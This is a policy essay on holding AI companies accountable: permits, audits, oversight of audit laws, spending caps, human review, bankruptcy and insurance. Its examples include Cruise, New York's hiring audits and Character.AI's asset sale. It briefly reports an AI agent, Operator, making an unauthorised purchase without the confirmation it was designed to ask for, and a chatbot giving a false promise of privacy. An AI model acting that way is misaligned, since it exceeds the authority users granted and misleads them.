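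California regulators had nearly all of what makes an obligation enforceable when they dealt with the self-driving car company Cruise. Cruise needed permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and its cars recorded video. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The department said Cruise had at first shown it only the footage from before the dragging, which Cruise denied. Three weeks after the crash, the department suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, partly because it thought Cruise had misrepresented how safe its cars were. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car pull over.

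Several agencies also fined Cruise a total of about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for its owner, General Motors. Losing the permits was much worse because it stopped the driverless service. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 after spending about $10 billion on them, though the cost of competing with other companies was also a reason.

Most AI companies don't need a permit. Kun points out that makers of network equipment submit to outside tests because nobody would buy a device that didn't work with other devices, and that car owners submit to inspections because the law requires it. He thinks neither market nor legal pressure is strong enough yet to make AI products reliably accountable.

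Regulators can sometimes order a correction to the model itself. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a 2022 case in which WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy data that its Kurbo programme had collected from young children, along with any models built from it. Unlike a fine, an order like this prevents a company from leaving a faulty system running. In Europe, the AI Office has been able since August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

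### Audits and investigations

Auditors of AI systems have borrowed a method from research on discrimination. As Kun describes it, two testers who are alike except for one feature, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers repeat this many times to look for differences in treatment. An auditor could send the airline's chatbot 1,000 refund questions, each written once in fluent English and once in broken English, and compare how often each version gets a wrong answer. The auditor could do this without the airline's cooperation, but would need its help to find out why the answers differed.

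An audit before release can catch a fault before customers rely on the system, but it soon goes out of date. An airline using the system, for example, may change the system prompt or the model a month later. A certificate should name the version the auditor tested and lapse after any significant change, and someone should keep testing the live system. Investigators who arrive after an incident know what to look for, but the harm has already happened, and the company may limit what they examine.

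| Examiner | Usual access | Independence | What it can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Often unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off, by agreement | Taxpayers fund it, but developers can stop cooperating | Publish or warn ministers; it can't block a release |
| Evaluator working by agreement, such as METR or a paid contractor | Whatever the agreement allows, sometimes including transcripts and staff | A contractor wants to be hired again; METR has said that developers don't pay for its evaluations | Publish, except for what the developer may keep confidential |
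| Academic auditor | Usually only the product that customers see | High, though a company can close the auditor's account | Publish |
| Regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | It can demand documents and access to a model | It has legal powers, but may face political pressure | Impose fines and order changes |

Apart from regulators, the examiners with the best access to an AI system usually depend on the company to grant it. Academics are more independent but have less access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a system will miss faults that they could find with access to its weights or to documents about its training.

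Publicity can still have some effect. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs for identifying a person's gender from a photograph made far more errors with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test about a year later, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17%. The rate for Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, was 31.4%. Companies that sell to the public seem to respond when an auditor names them, but those that aren't named may not improve their products.

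### The OpenAI dismissals

An investigator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised doubts about how safely employees could talk. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October, a week before the company's public statement.

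According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the stated reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's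 near-term interests. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both could be partly true, since someone could break a confidentiality rule by giving an investigator information that mattered for safety. Either way, the next employee METR wants to interview has a reason to say less. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention private evaluators. An agreement signed before an investigation could specify which employees may speak to the investigators, what they may share, and who outside management settles confidentiality disputes.

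### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's experience shows that an audit requirement can achieve little when hardly anyone checks whether the audits exist. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose between job applicants. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias each year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

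The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is the share of its members that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, unless somebody brings a case under ordinary discrimination law.

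For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The law covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law.

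The city agency responsible for enforcement could have found out which. But a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they've never heard of. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

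Fines under the law can reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate violation, so an employer that ignored the law for a year could owe more than $500,000. But the chance of detection is so low that the expected penalty is close to zero.

### Limits that work beforehand

Some limits don't require anyone to detect a violation, because they make the harmful action impossible or limit the harm it does. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs in February 2025. Fowler had logged the agent into a grocery account but had not authorised a purchase. OpenAI had designed the agent to ask before irreversible actions such as purchases, but it bought the eggs without asking. A prepaid card with $10 on it would have prevented the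 purchase whether or not the agent asked.

The strictest limit is to withhold a permission. An airline's assistant that only explains refund rules doesn't need permission to issue refunds. If the airline wants it to issue them, the payment software could limit each refund to $200 and the daily total to $5,000. A fault that went unnoticed for a week would then cost the airline at most $35,000 in wrongful refunds. Companies can also make some actions reversible, for instance by holding large payments for an hour or keeping deleted files for a month.

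A licence also works before any harm occurs, because a company that could lose it has a reason to be careful. The registry in Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act* would work somewhat like a licence. Registered agents would have guaranteed access to certain large online platforms. In return, they would owe their users a duty of loyalty and could make only very limited commercial use of users' data. Independent bodies could do the vetting needed before registration, but the bill's summary doesn't mention any. If developers could choose and pay the body that vets their agents, it would have an incentive to approve too many, just as credit-rating agencies had an incentive to rate mortgage investments too highly before the 2008 financial crisis.

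Companies often rely on human approval, which can easily become a formality. Suppose the airline's agent proposes 10,000 refunds a day. One employee would have at most 2.9 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Reviewing each for two minutes would take about 42 employees. The airline could instead let the agent pay small refunds within its daily cap and send only the 200 largest to one person, who would have more than two minutes for each. Stanford Law School's essay suggests imagining that a company uses an AI system a hundred times as much, and working out who would review the additional decisions and who could stop the system.

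A reviewer's approval is a real check only if the reviewer has enough time, the evidence behind the proposal, the knowledge to judge it, and the authority to refuse without getting into trouble for slowing things down. A 99.9% approval rate could mean that the reviews are a formality or that the agent is good at its job. A better test is to plant some proposals with known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test their security screeners in a similar way, by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag. If the airline's reviewers caught only two of 50 planted errors, the airline couldn't credibly claim that people check its refunds.

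### Character.AI's bankruptcy

When such limits fail, an injured person needs the company to have money. Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued after her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Lawsuits were probably not the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites 404 Media figures that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year and was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August.

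Garcia and several other families had settled their cases before the bankruptcy. People with unresolved claims are in a worse position because bankruptcy automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company, and lenders with a claim on particular assets usually get paid first. A claimant can still pursue other defendants, such as Google in Garcia's case, if those defendants share the blame. States can usually continue cases that enforce consumer-protection law, but they can't simply collect any money they're awarded. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes a consumer-protection case that Kentucky brought in January.

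The company is trying to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, signed a contract that required a court order freeing the buyer from liability for any user's earlier interactions with the chatbots. On those terms, the chatbots could continue under the same name, but someone they had harmed before the sale could claim only against what was left of the old company.

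This seems unfair to victims, but buyers would pay less if they also took on unknown claims, which would leave less money for everyone the company owes. The company also warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if it received no workable bid.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million, as Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. If Disney pays entirely in cash, the two sales will bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than Character.ai owed when it filed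 for bankruptcy, even before the costs of the bankruptcy. The court still has to approve both sales, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

The sale also includes the company's records. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the original plan covered conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, along with the company's internal risk scores for users it had flagged. In one test that Jones describes, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist wrote that anything the user shared would stay private, and added, "That's a promise." The contract for the opening bid did not bind the buyer to the company's own privacy promises or to the chatbot's.

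*Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) lists the objections of 42 attorneys general, including that the buyer would not have to honor deletion requests and that bidders knew more than the court about the company's safety failures. Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it, and the company tried to keep its backer's name secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge required disclosure of the backer before approving the opening bid, which revealed that it was the investment firm Octave Advisors.

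The company now says that the buyer will not receive any accounts or data belonging to users under 18. This protects children's privacy, but a child who has a claim might need the conversations in that data to prove it. The flagged users' risk scores could also help show what the company knew. The court could keep the company from deleting this evidence when it closes by giving the records to an independent custodian until the claims are settled or the deadline for bringing them passes.

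Jones wants the court to pause the sale of the data and models until the court knows how the company built the models. According to the states, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. A Kurbo-style order to destroy particular models would require these records, and the records would be much easier to examine before the sale.

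### Insurance, bonds and compensation funds

A bond would have given people with claims against Character.AI another source of money. The company would have paid a fee to a surety, usually an insurer, which would promise to pay claimants up to a fixed amount if the company didn't. The surety could then try to recover the money from the company. US law requires coal-mining companies to post bonds before they dig, so there is money to restore the land if they don't. Setting the amount is hard, because a small bond may not cover the damage and a large one may keep a harmless startup from opening.

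Liability insurance shifts the loss to an insurer, which weakens the penalty on the company. The company still has a reason to be careful if it pays the first part of each claim and its premiums rise afterward. The insurer also has a reason to examine the company, because its own money is at risk, and it can refuse to insure a company that keeps no logs. A government could require this insurance, as most do for cars, but this works only if insurers are willing to sell it.

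Many insurers are reluctant to cover AI liabilities. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude them from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A company's general liability policy may therefore no longer cover its chatbot. Some specialists do offer AI coverage. In 2025, for instance, Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

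Insurers are particularly worried about many customers having losses at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million to a chatbot error in a given year. The insurer would pay an average of $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, its bill will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. But if all the companies use the same model and one bad update affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million, but the insurer needs $1 billion in reserve. It could limit how many users of the same model it insures, or the government could cover losses above a certain amount.

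Haykel discusses two alternatives to ordinary liability. One offers companies immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure, which would be a bad bargain for the public if the audits were as poorly enforced as New York's. The other is a no-fault fund, which pays victims without establishing who was to blame. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. A similar levy on AI companies could pay people even after the company that harmed them had failed. But careful and careless companies would pay the same unless the levy depended on their safety records.

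### The burden on small companies

Many of these duties cost roughly the same whatever the company's size, so they may favor large firms. A $200,000 audit would cost 10% of revenue for a startup with $2 million in revenue, but only 0.002% for a company with $10 billion. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence of this effect. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites' use of outside technology vendors fell by 15% in the week after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted longer in advertising.

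It would be better to base a company's duties on how many people use its system and how badly it could hurt them than on the company's revenue. The usual approach is to exempt small companies, as SB 53 does by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of how much harm a company can do. Character.AI had millions of young users, yet its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, a rate of about $64 million a year. A shop with a refund chatbot might need only a log and a spending cap, while a companion chatbot for teenagers should need an outside audit and a bond even if a startup runs it.

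Some rules can help small companies compete. Warner's bill aims to let startups compete on equal terms by giving their agents access to the big platforms. A reliable certificate could also help customers trust a company they haven't heard of, when they might otherwise choose a familiar brand. Some startups still couldn't afford the audits or the insurance. But if a startup can't afford insurance because its product is likely to hurt people, exempting it would leave those people to bear the losses.
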